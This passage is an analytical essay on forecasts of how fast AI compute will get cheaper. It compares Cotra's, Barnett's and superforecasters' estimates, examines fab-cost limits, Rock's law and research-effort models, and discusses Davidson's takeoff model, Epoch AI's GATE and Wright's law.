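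Some of the forecasters' reasons for expecting high prices resembled Barnett's. They wrote that the easy improvements come first, that progress might have been slowing since 2010, and that physical limits were approaching. They also raised possibilities that he hadn't, such as a war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, or weak demand for more efficient chips. One team thought FLOP/s might stop rising while designers improved memory instead. As reasons to expect lower prices, forecasters mentioned optical and quantum computing and a possible return to the older trend of tenfold gains every four or eight years.

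The forecasts were based partly on bad data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article the question referred to, so they predicted future prices worse than the industry had already achieved. The median forecast for 2024 converts to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. When Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in 2023, the best GPUs already delivered about six times that.

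How the wrong 2024 price affects the 4.1-year halving time depends on how the forecasters arrived at their 2050 prices. If they applied a rate of decline to a starting price, the error doesn't affect the rate. If they judged the 2050 price separately, correcting the 2024 price reduces the fall from about 80-fold to about 14-fold and lengthens the halving time to nearly seven years. But forecasters who knew how good chips already were might have expected more from later ones. The 4.1 years is therefore weak evidence about what well-informed forecasters would have said.

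The superforecasters' records also give little reason to defer to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Scores on those questions can't test a price forecast for 2050.

### Chips built for AI

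Barnett's figures describe computing in general, and the tournament asked about widely used processors. Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that AI forecasters should care about the price of compute for large training runs, which might fall faster. Designers can specialise chips for AI, connect them with better networks and use less precise arithmetic. He thought specialisation could keep the price falling faster for perhaps ten years, but not permanently.

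Cotra had considered this too, and expected a one-time improvement of about sixfold within five to ten years. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she estimated that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give a factor of about two. The other factor of about three would come from communication (moving data around a chip), which she put at 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU and thought designers could bring closer to the cost of the arithmetic. The threefold estimate seems a little generous, since making the two costs equal would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5.

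A one-time gain like this is hard to distinguish from a faster trend while it is arriving. If a sixfold gain, or 2.6 doublings, arrives over ten years on top of an underlying doubling time of 3.5 years, price-performance appears to double every 1.8 years. After that, the doubling time returns to 3.5 years, with price-performance about nine years ahead of where it would have been. Over 50 years, the total improvement is about 120,000-fold instead of 20,000-fold, well short of the millionfold improvement that Cotra's rate gives.

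Shortening numbers has an especially clear limit, because a designer who starts with 16-bit numbers can halve their length only four times before reaching a single bit.

Epoch AI's measure counts bit-operations, which removes most of the benefit of shorter numbers, so something else must explain its recent doubling time of 1.7 years. The threefold gain that Cotra expected from cheaper communication would be enough to explain that rate if it all arrived within five years, on top of a 3.5-year doubling time. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility means that a fast rate since 2023 is compatible with Barnett's slow underlying one.

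### How the forecasts have fared

So far Cotra's rate has been more accurate than the slower ones. Her halving time implies that FLOP per dollar grows 32% a year, while Barnett's 3.5 years implies 22% and the superforecasters' 4.1 years implies 18%. Alexander's verdict that Cotra was close on FLOP per dollar rests on a scorecard by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Epoch AI's figures at the time implied growth of between 35% and about 60% a year, depending on the years measured. Its latest estimate is 49% a year since 2023.

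Cotra's estimate of the level of compute per dollar was less accurate than her estimate of its growth rate. In 2022 she raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly tenfold. Hadshar quotes her as giving three reasons. She had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times more powerful per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less, and had assumed that training used a third of a chip's peak speed when about half had become possible. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by between 6 and 14. At her growth rate, a nearly tenfold error in the starting value shifts every later date in the price forecast by about eight years. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example, at about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, falls between her two estimates,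 so the level depends heavily on what a buyer pays and how well they use the chip.

Five years of fast improvement can't settle the rate for the next fifty, partly because five years is a small share of the total. Suppose price-performance doubles every 1.7 years for five years and every 3.5 years for the following 45. That gives about 16 doublings, or an average doubling time of 3.2 years, which is closer to Barnett's figure than to Cotra's.

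Five years of data are also weak evidence about which long-run rate is right. A doubling time of 2.5 years would produce 2 doublings in five years, and one of 3.5 years would produce 1.4. That difference of 0.6 doublings is small compared with how much growth has varied. There were about 3.3 doublings every five years at the older rate that Cotra described, and about 1.4 in the slow decade, so a five-year period could easily be one doubling above or below the long-run average.

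If that variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, five years at Epoch AI's recent rate are about twice as likely under the 2.5-year hypothesis as under the 3.5-year one. Someone who started with a 20% chance on the faster rate, roughly as Barnett did, should move to about a third. Reaching almost 90% would take about five such periods in a row, or 25 years, and longer if a fast period makes another one more likely.

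The same calculation also weakens Barnett's evidence. The slow decade favours a doubling time of 3.5 years over 2.5 by only about 1.4 to 1. His case therefore depends less on those ten years of data than on the physical reasons for the slowdown, and Dennard scaling has not returned despite a few fast years.

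## The objection that fab cost must be projected too

Cotra and Barnett disagree about how fast price-performance will grow, but both project it for decades without projecting what the factories would cost. The chip-industry commenter who explained why stacking transistors doesn't make them much cheaper also objected to this omission, in the discussion under Barnett's February 2022 critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

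The objection is that expensive fabs made the dense chips, so anyone who extends an exponential trend in compute should explain why it will hold when Rock's law, the exponential rise in fab cost, won't under the same assumptions. If fab cost stays on its trend, it will eventually exceed what anyone could pay. If it falls below the trend, chips will have to keep improving without the ever more expensive fabs that have produced the improvements so far.

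The commenter thought it plausible that much of the trend in computing comes from spending a rising share of the world economy on computing, which can't go on forever. The writer Gwern similarly suggests in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the costs and risks of fabs may be a major limit on Moore's law, and that forecasters have almost entirely overlooked them.

The argument doesn't establish which trend will break. Fab cost could level off while chips keep improving, and a forecaster who expects this can answer the objection by giving a reason for it. Cotra doesn't mention fab cost in her three reasons for a 2.5-year halving time, nor does Barnett in his reasons for a slower one.

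### When one fab would cost as much as the world produces

The commenter starts with Fab 18, a factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The factory cost $17 billion and began operating in 2020. World economic output that year was about $85 trillion, 5,000 times as much.

If fab cost doubles every 4 years and the world economy every 25, fab cost gains a quarter of a doubling each year and the economy gains one twenty-fifth. The gap closes at the difference between the two:

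gap in 2020 = log₂(5,000) ≈ 12.3 doublings

time to close it = 12.3 ÷ (1/4 − 1/25) ≈ 58.5 years

On these assumptions, a single fab would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year, about $430 trillion, in about 2079. The commenter treats this date as an upper bound, since nobody could spend close to the world's entire output on fabs. A fab would cost 1% of world output, or $1.8 trillion, in about 2047.

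The starting values have little effect on the crossover date. If Fab 18 had cost half as much, the crossover would come less than five years later. The doubling time of fab cost matters much more, and the commenter acknowledged that people dispute it, citing a McKinsey estimate that fab cost rose 13% a year from 2001 to 2014. At that rate, fab cost doubles about every 5.5 years and the crossover moves to about 2107.

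The calculation also treats inflation inconsistently. People usually quote fab costs in nominal dollars, but the 25-year doubling time for the economy comes from an OECD projection of about 3% annual growth after inflation. With 2% inflation added, the world economy doubles about every 14 years in nominal dollars, and the crossover comes a decade or more later.

| Fab cost doubles every | World economy doubles every | One fab costs 1% of world output | One fab costs all of it |
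|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 25 years | 2047 | 2079 |
| 4 years | 14 years | 2052 | 2089 |
| 5.5 years | 25 years | 2060 | 2107 |
| 5.5 years | 14 years | 2071 | 2131 |

In every row, fab cost eventually overtakes the economy because it keeps doubling faster. But the dates in the last column span half a century, and the later ones fall outside a 50-year forecast. The 1% dates are more useful, because a $1.8 trillion factory would be very hard to finance, and three of the four fall within 50 years of Cotra's 2020 report.

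### How a doubling time of 3.5 years becomes 20

The commenter also estimated how much price-performance growth would slow if fab cost had to stay at a constant share of the economy. Fab cost would then double every 25 years instead of every 4, which is about six times slower. If the recent 3.5-year doubling of price-performance were "fab-driven", it would slow by the same factor, to a doubling time of around 20 years.

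Over four years, fab cost doubles once and price-performance, at a 3.5-year doubling time, doubles 4 ÷ 3.5 = 1.14 times. If those 1.14 doublings came entirely from the more expensive fab, and if that exchange rate never changes, then 25 years of growth in fab cost also yields 1.14 doublings:

25 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 22 years per doubling

The conclusion depends on the strong assumption that price-performance rises only because fabs get more expensive. The correlation between the two doesn't establish this. Part of the growth in FLOP per dollar comes from changes that work on any production line, such as circuits designed for AI or lower-precision arithmetic. If half of the growth depended on fab cost and the rest continued regardless, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 years to about 6, and if a quarter did, to about 4.4. The commenter presented the 20-year figure as conditional and didn't claim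 that the condition holds.

The slowdown also needn't start immediately. In 2020 a leading fab cost only 0.02% of world output, so that share could grow a lot before reaching a limit. Suppose fab cost follows Rock's law until a fab costs 1% of world output in 2047, then grows with the economy. Even if price-performance were driven entirely by fab cost, it would rise about 190-fold between 2025 and 2075, compared with 20,000-fold if it kept doubling every 3.5 years and 5-fold if it doubled every 22 years. Most of the 190-fold gain comes before 2047, so the objection does little to weaken forecasts for the 2030s.

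### Moore's own crossover

Moore used similar reasoning in his 1995 projection of chip sales and returned to it in a talk to chip engineers, *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003). He said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever, and that projecting one far enough always ends in some kind of catastrophe. Answering questions afterwards, he said that when he last plotted the industry's revenue against world GDP, the lines met in 2017, when "we took over the entire economy." He said this clearly couldn't happen, and he wasn't optimistic enough to think chipmakers would speed up the growth of the whole world economy, so he concluded that the industry's revenue growth had to slow.

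It isn't clear which revenue he plotted, because the transcript marks the word before "revenue" as inaudible. His other figures imply that chip sales alone wouldn't have reached world GDP by 2017. He said they had grown about 14% a year over 35 years and were roughly 1% of the US economy. If the US economy grows 5% a year in nominal terms, chip sales growing at that 14% rate wouldn't match it until about 2059, and would match the world economy later still. That is close to the mid-century date he gave in 1995. He was probably plotting a larger industry, such as all electronics, or extending a period of unusually fast growth.

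Moore reasoned the same way as the commenter, and he was right that the revenue trend would break, since the industry did not grow to the size of the world economy in 2017. But Moore's law continued, with transistor counts doubling about every two years up to 2021. Even if one of the industry's trends can't continue, that doesn't show that the others are about to end.

However, a limit on fab cost is more likely than a limit on revenue to slow the improvement of chips. Chips can get better without customers spending more on them, but fab cost is what the industry pays to make them better. When asked what would happen if Moore's law hit a wall, Moore said that either the number of transistors or the revenue would fall below its curve, and that he expected a gradual decline rather than an abrupt stop.

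### Expensive fabs can make cheap transistors

A second commenter under Barnett's post gave the main reply to the first, pointing out that the output of leading fabs had grown exponentially along with their cost, which kept the cost of each chip fairly steady.

Moore gave the same explanation for lithography machines. He remembered thinking that a $1 million machine would be prohibitively expensive, but by 2003 the industry was paying more than $10 million for one. Moore said the cost of a transistor kept falling because the machines became more productive as they became more expensive.

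The chip-industry analyst Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law 101*, worked out how fast costs can rise before they cause trouble. He starts from a condition that he credits to Moore, that the industry's growth won't suffer as long as the cost per function (in effect, per transistor) drops by at least 30% each time the number of transistors doubles. Let C be the number of transistors on a chip, T the cost of making the chip and M the cost per transistor, so that M = T ÷ C. From one process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) to the next:

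C doubles

M falls to 0.7 of its old value

T = M × C, so T changes by a factor of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

The cost of making a given area of silicon can therefore rise 40% with each node and still leave each transistor 30% cheaper. That 40% rise includes all costs, such as the fab, materials and labour. This simple version assumes that the size of each wafer (the disc of silicon that a fab cuts into chips) and the fraction of chips that work stay the same. Hutcheson then adds terms for both, because larger wafers and fewer defects let the cost of a wafer rise faster.

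Rock's law fits this allowance almost exactly. With a new node every two years, a fab cost that doubles every four years rises 41% per node. If each new fab processes as many wafers as the last one, its capital cost per wafer rises 41% too, and with twice as many transistors on each wafer, capital cost per transistor falls by about 30%. The same result follows from the doubling times:

fab cost grows as 2^(t/4)

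transistors made per fab grow as 2^(t/2)

capital per transistor = 2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/2) = 2^(−t/4)

So capital cost per transistor halves every four years while the cost of a fab doubles. Chip costs can keep falling under Rock's law as long as someone can pay for the fab.

On this arithmetic, rising fab cost doesn't by itself make chips more expensive, but the crossover remains because Hutcheson's rule limits only the cost of each unit, not the size of the initial investment. A fab that cost the whole of world output would make extremely cheap transistors by this rule, but nobody could build it.

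It also depends on output continuing to rise with cost, which newer machines make less certain. When Moore spoke, the industry was developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer details. Moore joked that EUV would at least keep the price of lithography tools rising exponentially. According to the commenter, an EUV machine costs about 2.5 times as much as an older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine and processes about 40% as many wafer passes a year, so the machine cost per pass is about six times as high.

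The comparison isn't like for like, because one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes, and the finer pattern holds more transistors. Still, an EUV pass has to do the work of about six DUV passes for the machine to match the older one on capital cost. Moore's reply held up for the machines of the decades he was describing, but it may not hold for later ones.

### One fab and all fabs

The crossover calculation concerns the price of one fab, but the world's total spending is that price multiplied by the number of fabs, which Rock's law doesn't predict. Total spending can stay affordable as each fab gets more expensive if companies build fewer of them.

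Suppose, for illustration, that the industry built five leading-edge fabs a year in 2020 at $17 billion each, for a total of $85 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. If spending stays at 0.1% of world output while fab cost doubles every four years, the number of new fabs it can pay for halves about every 4.8 years. Transistor output per fab doubles every two years, so the capacity added worldwide each year still doubles about every 3.4 years. Capital cost per transistor still halves every four years, so in principle price-performance doesn't have to slow.

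On a budget of 0.1% of world output, the number of new fabs the industry can afford falls to one a year by about 2031, one every two years by 2036 and one every ten years by 2047. If a new process node arrives every two years and needs at least one new fab, the budget becomes too small around 2036, four decades before the crossover, when one fab would cost as much as the whole world economy. Raising the budget tenfold, to 1% of world output, postpones that shortfall only to about 2052. The date at which the industry can no longer afford one fab per generation therefore matters much more than the crossover date.

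Total spending on chips has also outgrown the economy in the past, though it grew much less than chip output. Over the 35 years that Moore charted, the number of transistors shipped each year rose about 300-million-fold and revenue rose 80-fold. An economy with 3% real growth and 4% inflation would have grown only about 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher revenue accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in transistors shipped, and cheaper transistors account for the rest. So the commenter was partly right that the world had been spending a rising share of its output on chips. But the higher revenue may also have made transistors cheaper by paying for better fabs and more research, and we can't tell from these figures how much.

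### Nobody can build 0.02 fabs

The commenter answered the productivity reply by pointing out that fabs come in whole numbers. Suppose the world economy could pay for 2 fabs in one decade, each making X chips a year. A decade or more later, fabs are 100 times as expensive and 100 times as productive, so the world economy (ignoring its growth) can pay for only 0.02 of one. Total output would be unchanged if fabs were divisible, because 0.02 × 100X = 2X, but 0.02 of a fab can't make any chips.

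Companies would presumably build a smaller fab instead, as the second commenter expected. That commenter inferred that smaller fabs must make more expensive chips, because otherwise companies would already prefer several cheap fabs to one enormous one. Transistor density would then keep growing strongly, but more slowly than under Moore's law. The chip-industry commenter replied that a fab costing one-fiftieth as much would produce much less than one-fiftieth of the output, because economies of scale in chipmaking are very large and companies already build fabs near the most efficient size. Density might suffer too, since engineers learn to make denser chips partly by running large fabs.

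A fab is hard to scale down because some of its machines are. To make EUV light, a machine drops beads of molten tin about 25 micrometres across and flattens each one with a weak laser pulse. A much stronger pulse then turns the tin into a plasma that gives off the light. A weaker laser would make no plasma, so the machine wouldn't work at all. Electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a beam of electrons, doesn't need this equipment but is many orders of magnitude slower. Running many beams side by side helps only up to a point, because beams that are too close repel each other and go off course.

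In 2021 ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, sold 42 of them for about €150 million each, and 81 DUV machines for about €61 million each. The commenter thought the industry was about 300-fold (2.5 orders of magnitude) away from selling roughly one machine a year. These sales suggest a smaller margin, since the €11.2 billion that customers spent on both kinds would have bought 75 EUV machines. If each new generation costs 2.5 times as much as the last, the same budget would buy only one machine after fewer than five more generations. The budget will presumably grow, which would delay that point.

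But the need for whole machines doesn't yet set a tight lower limit on a fab's size. The commenter estimated that a modern leading-edge fab might have ten EUV machines, so a company could in principle build one a tenth of the size. The fab would lose efficiency long before it got down to one machine. The two commenters agreed that the loss was probably substantial, but couldn't settle how large it would be. The chip-industry commenter said that most of the evidence was proprietary, and that the details were close to but outside their own expertise.

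The size of the loss determines most of the answer. Suppose that the budget for each fab grows only as fast as the economy from now on, while density stays on its trend. The fab that companies would ideally build then outgrows the one they can afford by 0.21 doublings a year. If halving a fab's budget multiplies its capital cost per transistor by a penalty p, then:

halvings of capital cost per transistor each year = 1/4 − 0.21 × log₂(p)

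| Output left after halving a fab's budget | Penalty p | Capital cost per transistor halves every | Improvement over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 years | about 5,800-fold |
| 40% | 1.25 | 5.5 years | about 560-fold |
| 33% | 1.5 | 8 years | about 80-fold |
| 25% | 2 | 25 years | 4-fold |

The top row is the pure productivity reply, and the bottom row gives a slowdown about as severe as the commenter's. Nobody in the exchange offered a figure for the penalty, which would rise steeply as fabs approached the size of a single production line. If the ideal fab kept using ten EUV machines, the affordable one would have only one after about 16 years.

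### What the forecasts need from fabs

Hutcheson's arithmetic can be reversed to calculate how fast fab costs can rise under each forecast. If transistor density doubles every two years and cheaper transistors are the only source of better price-performance, the cost of a wafer can rise about 35% per node with Barnett's 3.5-year doubling time, but only about 15% with Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time. Under Rock's law, capital cost per wafer rises 41% per node if the number of wafers per fab stays the same. Barnett's rate is therefore roughly compatible with Rock's law for as long as companies can afford the fabs. Cotra's rate requires another source of improvement, such as new fabs that each process about 23% more wafers than the last, or chip designs that get more FLOP out of each transistor.

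A forecaster can also answer the objection by assuming that Rock's law will end. Another commenter under Barnett's post, drawing on a point Cotra made, argued that compute would still get cheaper if chip technology stopped advancing, because manufacturers would produce the same designs in larger volumes and learn to make them for less. A fab would also stay at the leading edge for longer, which would spread its cost over more chips. If companies ran a fab at full price for 15 years instead of 5, capital cost per chip would fall threefold. That is a one-time gain of about 1.6 doublings, and Cotra's forecast needs 21. Stable technology could therefore soften a slowdown, but it couldn't make up for the loss of decades of increases in chip density.

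The objection therefore weakens long forecasts more than short ones, and forecasts of fast improvement more than forecasts of slow improvement. It doesn't establish that price-performance will double only every 20 years, because nobody in the exchange showed that fab spending drives all of the gains. But a forecast that runs past about 2050 depends on fabs that cost trillions of dollars, smaller fabs that stay nearly as efficient, or gains that don't come from fabs. Neither Cotra nor Barnett said which.

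## The case for deriving hardware trends from their inputs

Some forecasters estimate how much companies will spend on chip research and production, then calculate how much that spending will improve the chips, instead of extending any hardware trend directly. Price-performance is then a result of the forecast rather than an assumption. This is one answer to the objection about fab cost, because a forecast of fast progress has to include the growing budgets that pay for it.

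A forecaster can also derive only part of a forecast from inputs. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) derive AI progress from the stock of computing power and the number of people working in the field. But they take the exponential fall in the price of computation as given, and by their account it produces almost all the growth in the stock of computing power.

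### How much research Moore's law takes

The best-known measurement of the inputs comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They used a growth rate of 35% a year, which corresponds to transistor counts doubling every two years. This rate is compounded continuously, as is usual in growth economics, and is equivalent to 41% a year compounded annually.

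To measure research effort, they added up the research and development spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The division matters because a budget that only keeps up with pay doesn't buy any more research.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate throughout, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. Their published version (2020) puts the rise in research effort at "more than 18 times".

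The size of the rise depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also work on things unrelated to transistor density, so in one estimate Bloom and colleagues used each company's patents to estimate the share of its research that was about semiconductors, which reduced the rise to 8-fold. A broader count that gave less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips showed a 26-fold rise. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but this is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research they counted in 1971.

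### What slower growth in effort would do

In the growth model that Bloom and colleagues favour, research gets harder as the technology improves. Let A be the number of transistors on a chip, S the research effort, and α and β constants:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

The term A^(−β) shrinks as chips improve, so effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. The two effects cancel when

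growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

With research effort growing about 7% a year and transistor counts 35%, β is 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity by 13%, so the next doubling needs 15% more researchers to happen as quickly.

That is a mild penalty compared with the US economy as a whole, for which Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly mainly because the industry expanded its research so much and made so many improvements.

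If effort grew 3% a year instead of 7%, transistor counts would eventually grow 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15% a year. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate would eventually approach zero. But neither change happens at once. With constant effort, and starting from 35% growth, the equation has a simple solution:

A after t years ÷ A today = (1 + 0.07t)^5

| Growth in research effort | Eventual doubling time | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 50 years |
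|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 2 years | 33-fold | about 40,000,000-fold |
| 3% a year | 4.6 years | 20-fold | about 63,000-fold |
| None | Keeps lengthening | 14-fold | about 1,800-fold |

Even if the number of researchers stayed constant, chips would improve a great deal over 50 years, though more and more slowly. By the end, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about nine.

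### Why the fab cost argument gives a sharper slowdown

Under the fab cost argument, the doubling time for price-performance lengthens from 3.5 years to about 20. To compare the two arguments, suppose that research effort growing 7% a year produced the 3.5-year doubling time, and that effort then stops growing. Price-performance would still rise about 70-fold over 50 years, and nearly 70 years would pass before its doubling time reached 20 years. The fab cost argument gives only about a 5-fold gain over the same 50 years.

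The two calculations differ because one links fab cost to the level of price-performance, while the other links the amount of research to the speed of progress. In the fab cost argument, price-performance therefore stops improving if fabs stop getting more expensive. In the research equation, a constant number of researchers adds to earlier findings, whereas building another fab at the old price only adds capacity at the old standard.

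Companies need both the knowledge to make a chip and a fab to make it in. The research equation is therefore too optimistic if they learn how to make a denser chip but can't afford the fab, and the fab cost argument is too pessimistic if researchers find ways to make better chips in fabs of the same price.

The comparison assumes flat research effort, even though the fab cost argument lets fab spending grow with the economy. Wages tend to rise about as fast as output per worker, so a research budget that stays at a fixed share of GDP pays for a roughly fixed share of the workforce. If the workforce stops growing, so does research effort. A forecaster who lets research spending grow 3% a year with GDP and then uses the table's 3% row has counted rising pay as additional research.

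### Davidson's hardware model

Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI forecasting while at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built on Cotra's framework but dropped her constant 2.5-year doubling time. He fitted a growth model to historical data on hardware R&D and found that each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

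FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative R&D spending)^5

This is the research-effort equation in another form, with β again equal to 0.2. The growth rate of a cumulative total is this year's spending divided by the total so far, so the same spending produces less growth as the total gets larger. The matching values of β are partly a coincidence, because Bloom and colleagues compared transistor counts with numbers of researchers, while Davidson compared FLOP per dollar with inflation-adjusted spending.

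Cumulative spending had recently been growing about 5% a year, so the model gives 25% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling every 2.8 years, which is close to Cotra's rate. The forecasts diverge after what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments recognise how much AI could be worth. He assumes annual hardware R&D spending then grows 17% a year, based partly on the growth of American defence and space research after the Second World War.

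If cumulative spending also grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But cumulative spending includes decades of smaller budgets, so its growth rate rises slowly. It takes about eight years to pass 10% a year, at which point FLOP per dollar is doubling every 1.4 years.

The model also limits hardware R&D spending to 1% of world GDP. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts semiconductor R&D at about $70 billion a year and world output at $85 trillion. If spending grew 17% a year from that level and the economy grew 3%, spending would reach the limit in about 18 years. It could then grow only as fast as the economy, and the doubling time of FLOP per dollar would gradually lengthen to 4.6 years. In Davidson's model, investment alone makes hardware progress speed up and then slow down over a long period, whereas Cotra's forecast assumes a constant rate until progress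 suddenly stops.

The spending assumptions are much less reliable than the arithmetic. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Its forecast also looks too slow so far. In the forecast, FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, but Epoch AI's measure of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Davidson had suspected that FLOP per dollar might grow faster than forecast, because R&D spending could more than double in a single jump before growing more steadily. In his model, a jump of about 60% would be enough for a 1.7-year doubling time. One-off gains from designing chips for AI could also explain the faster growth.

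### When AI does some of the research

If AI systems can do chip research, effort no longer depends only on how many people companies can hire. In Davidson's model, if AI automates half the tasks in hardware R&D, researchers can concentrate on the other half, so the work done each year at least doubles. FLOP per dollar then grows at least twice as fast for a while, until the extra progress makes further improvements harder to find.

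Laboratories and equipment limit this effect, because software can't replace them. Davidson guesses that an unlimited supply of AI researchers, with no additional equipment, would speed up hardware progress about 100-fold. If research effort rises tenfold and then stays constant, the research-effort equation with β at 0.2 gives about 15 doublings of transistor count in ten years, compared with five under Moore's law. Fifteen doublings would require a new process node about every eight months, but a fab alone takes about two years to build.

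With AI, progress could therefore exceed the historical trend as well as fall short of it. But neither calculation is evidence that AI has already sped up chip research. Testing that would require data on how long chip companies take to design and introduce each new generation with and without AI.

### GATE

Davidson chose the growth of R&D spending by hand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, calculates that too. Each year a simulated planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research to maximize the long-run value of consumption. Spending more on hardware research therefore leaves less for the other uses.

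GATE measures hardware efficiency, H, as FLOP per year per dollar of hardware investment. If I is annual spending on hardware R&D, then

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × (share of the doublings still left)

The constant θ is set so that the model matches recent growth. The exponent φ plays the same role as β above. The exponent λ allows for diminishing returns to spending more in a single year, for instance because research teams duplicate each other's work. The last term slows growth as hardware approaches a physical limit. When half the possible doublings remain, growth is half as fast as it would otherwise be.

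| GATE setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency at the start of 2025 | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar |
| Maximum hardware efficiency | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar |
| Initial growth in hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years |
| Initial hardware R&D | $100 billion a year |
| λ | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.077 |

The defaults for λ and φ are inconsistent. In the long run, each doubling of R&D spending produces λ ÷ φ doublings of hardware efficiency. Epoch AI cites Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for this ratio and calculates φ as 0.4 ÷ 5.2, where 0.4 is an estimate of λ for human labour. It then reduces λ to 0.14 to measure R&D in money instead of labour, but leaves φ unchanged. This lowers the ratio to 1.8, although Davidson had already estimated 5.2 from spending.

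Leaving the physical limit aside, a ratio of 5.2 means R&D spending has to grow about 5% a year to keep hardware efficiency growing at 27.5% a year. Over 50 years, that takes spending from $100 billion to $1.4 trillion. With a ratio of 1.8, spending has to grow 15% a year and reaches about $190 trillion, which is more than the world economy now produces in a year. A forecaster could conclude from the same model that Cotra's growth rate is affordable or absurd, depending on whether λ and φ are in the same units.

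GATE's physical limit also matters a great deal. The gains below come from putting two fixed paths of R&D spending into the equation, instead of letting the planner choose:

| Hardware R&D spending | Gain in 50 years without the limit | Gain in 50 years with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 billion a year | about 12,000-fold | about 840-fold |
| Grows 15% a year | about 900,000-fold | about 5,600-fold |

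With the limit, 50 years of rapidly rising research budgets improve the result only about sevenfold, versus about 75-fold without it. When budgets rise this fast, nearly all of the slowdown comes from the assumed limit and the assumed steady fading of growth on the way to it. Epoch AI allows for a limit 100 times higher or lower than the default.

GATE models production separately, by raising the cost of hardware when buyers want a lot of it quickly. With the default settings, adding hardware equal to half the existing stock within a year costs 3.75 times as much per unit as adding it very slowly, and adding hardware equal to the entire stock costs ten times as much. The higher costs represent shortages of fabs, lithography machines and specialised materials.

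Neither GATE nor Davidson's model tracks the price of a single leading-edge fab or the smallest size at which it works efficiently. Both make research spending consistent with progress, but either could still project chips that only a multi-trillion-dollar factory could make.

### Wright's law

Progress may also depend on production itself. Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Under this law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If Q is the number of units ever made, and a and b are constants, then

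unit cost = a × Q^(−b)

Workers and engineers learn by making things, so a company that doubles its cumulative output has had more chances to remove defects and waste. A forecaster who accepts this would project chip production and calculate the cost from that projection.

The trouble is that production of chips has itself grown exponentially. If Q grows at a steady rate m, then

unit cost ∝ e^(−b × m × t)

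This is an ordinary exponential trend in time, with a rate of b × m. Cost data alone can't show whether production caused the fall or cost would have fallen at the same rate anyway.

Moore's figures for chip sales fit Wright's law and a time trend equally well if production and price both changed steadily. Over 35 years, the number of transistors shipped annually doubled about 28 times. It grew so much faster than revenue that the average price of a transistor fell nearly four-million-fold, which is about 22 halvings. At steady rates, the price fell 42% with each doubling of production, as in Wright's law, and halved every 1.6 years, as in a time trend.

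The time trend and Wright's law give very different forecasts once production growth slows. If cumulative production then doubled only every five years, the price would fall nearly 6,000-fold over the next 20 years under the time trend, but about ninefold under Wright's law. Hindcasts can help forecasters choose between the two, but mainly for technologies whose production growth has changed.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. People find more uses for transistors as they get cheaper, so falling prices raise production even if manufacturers learn nothing from making more of them. A forecaster who attributes the whole historical relationship between production and cost to learning would then overestimate how much additional production lowers cost.

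### Extrapolated parameters

The research equation has the same weakness as Wright's law. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main calculation, so doubling research effort immediately doubles the flow of improvements. Over the past 50 years, effort grew 7% a year and transistor counts grew 35%. If λ is 0.4, β has to be 0.08 to fit that history. Both versions fit equally well as long as the two growth rates were steady.

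The two versions still give different forecasts when the growth of effort changes. If effort stays constant, transistor counts rise about 1,800-fold in 50 years in the first version and 57,000-fold in the second. Deriving progress from inputs therefore means extrapolating elasticities instead of a growth rate, and elasticities are hardest to estimate when past growth was smooth.

Evidence from other fields can help fill the gap, but it may not transfer well. Epoch AI uses a value of 0.4 from research on Stockfish, a chess program, because the data for it were much better than for other software. Improving a chess program is very different from developing a lithography machine.

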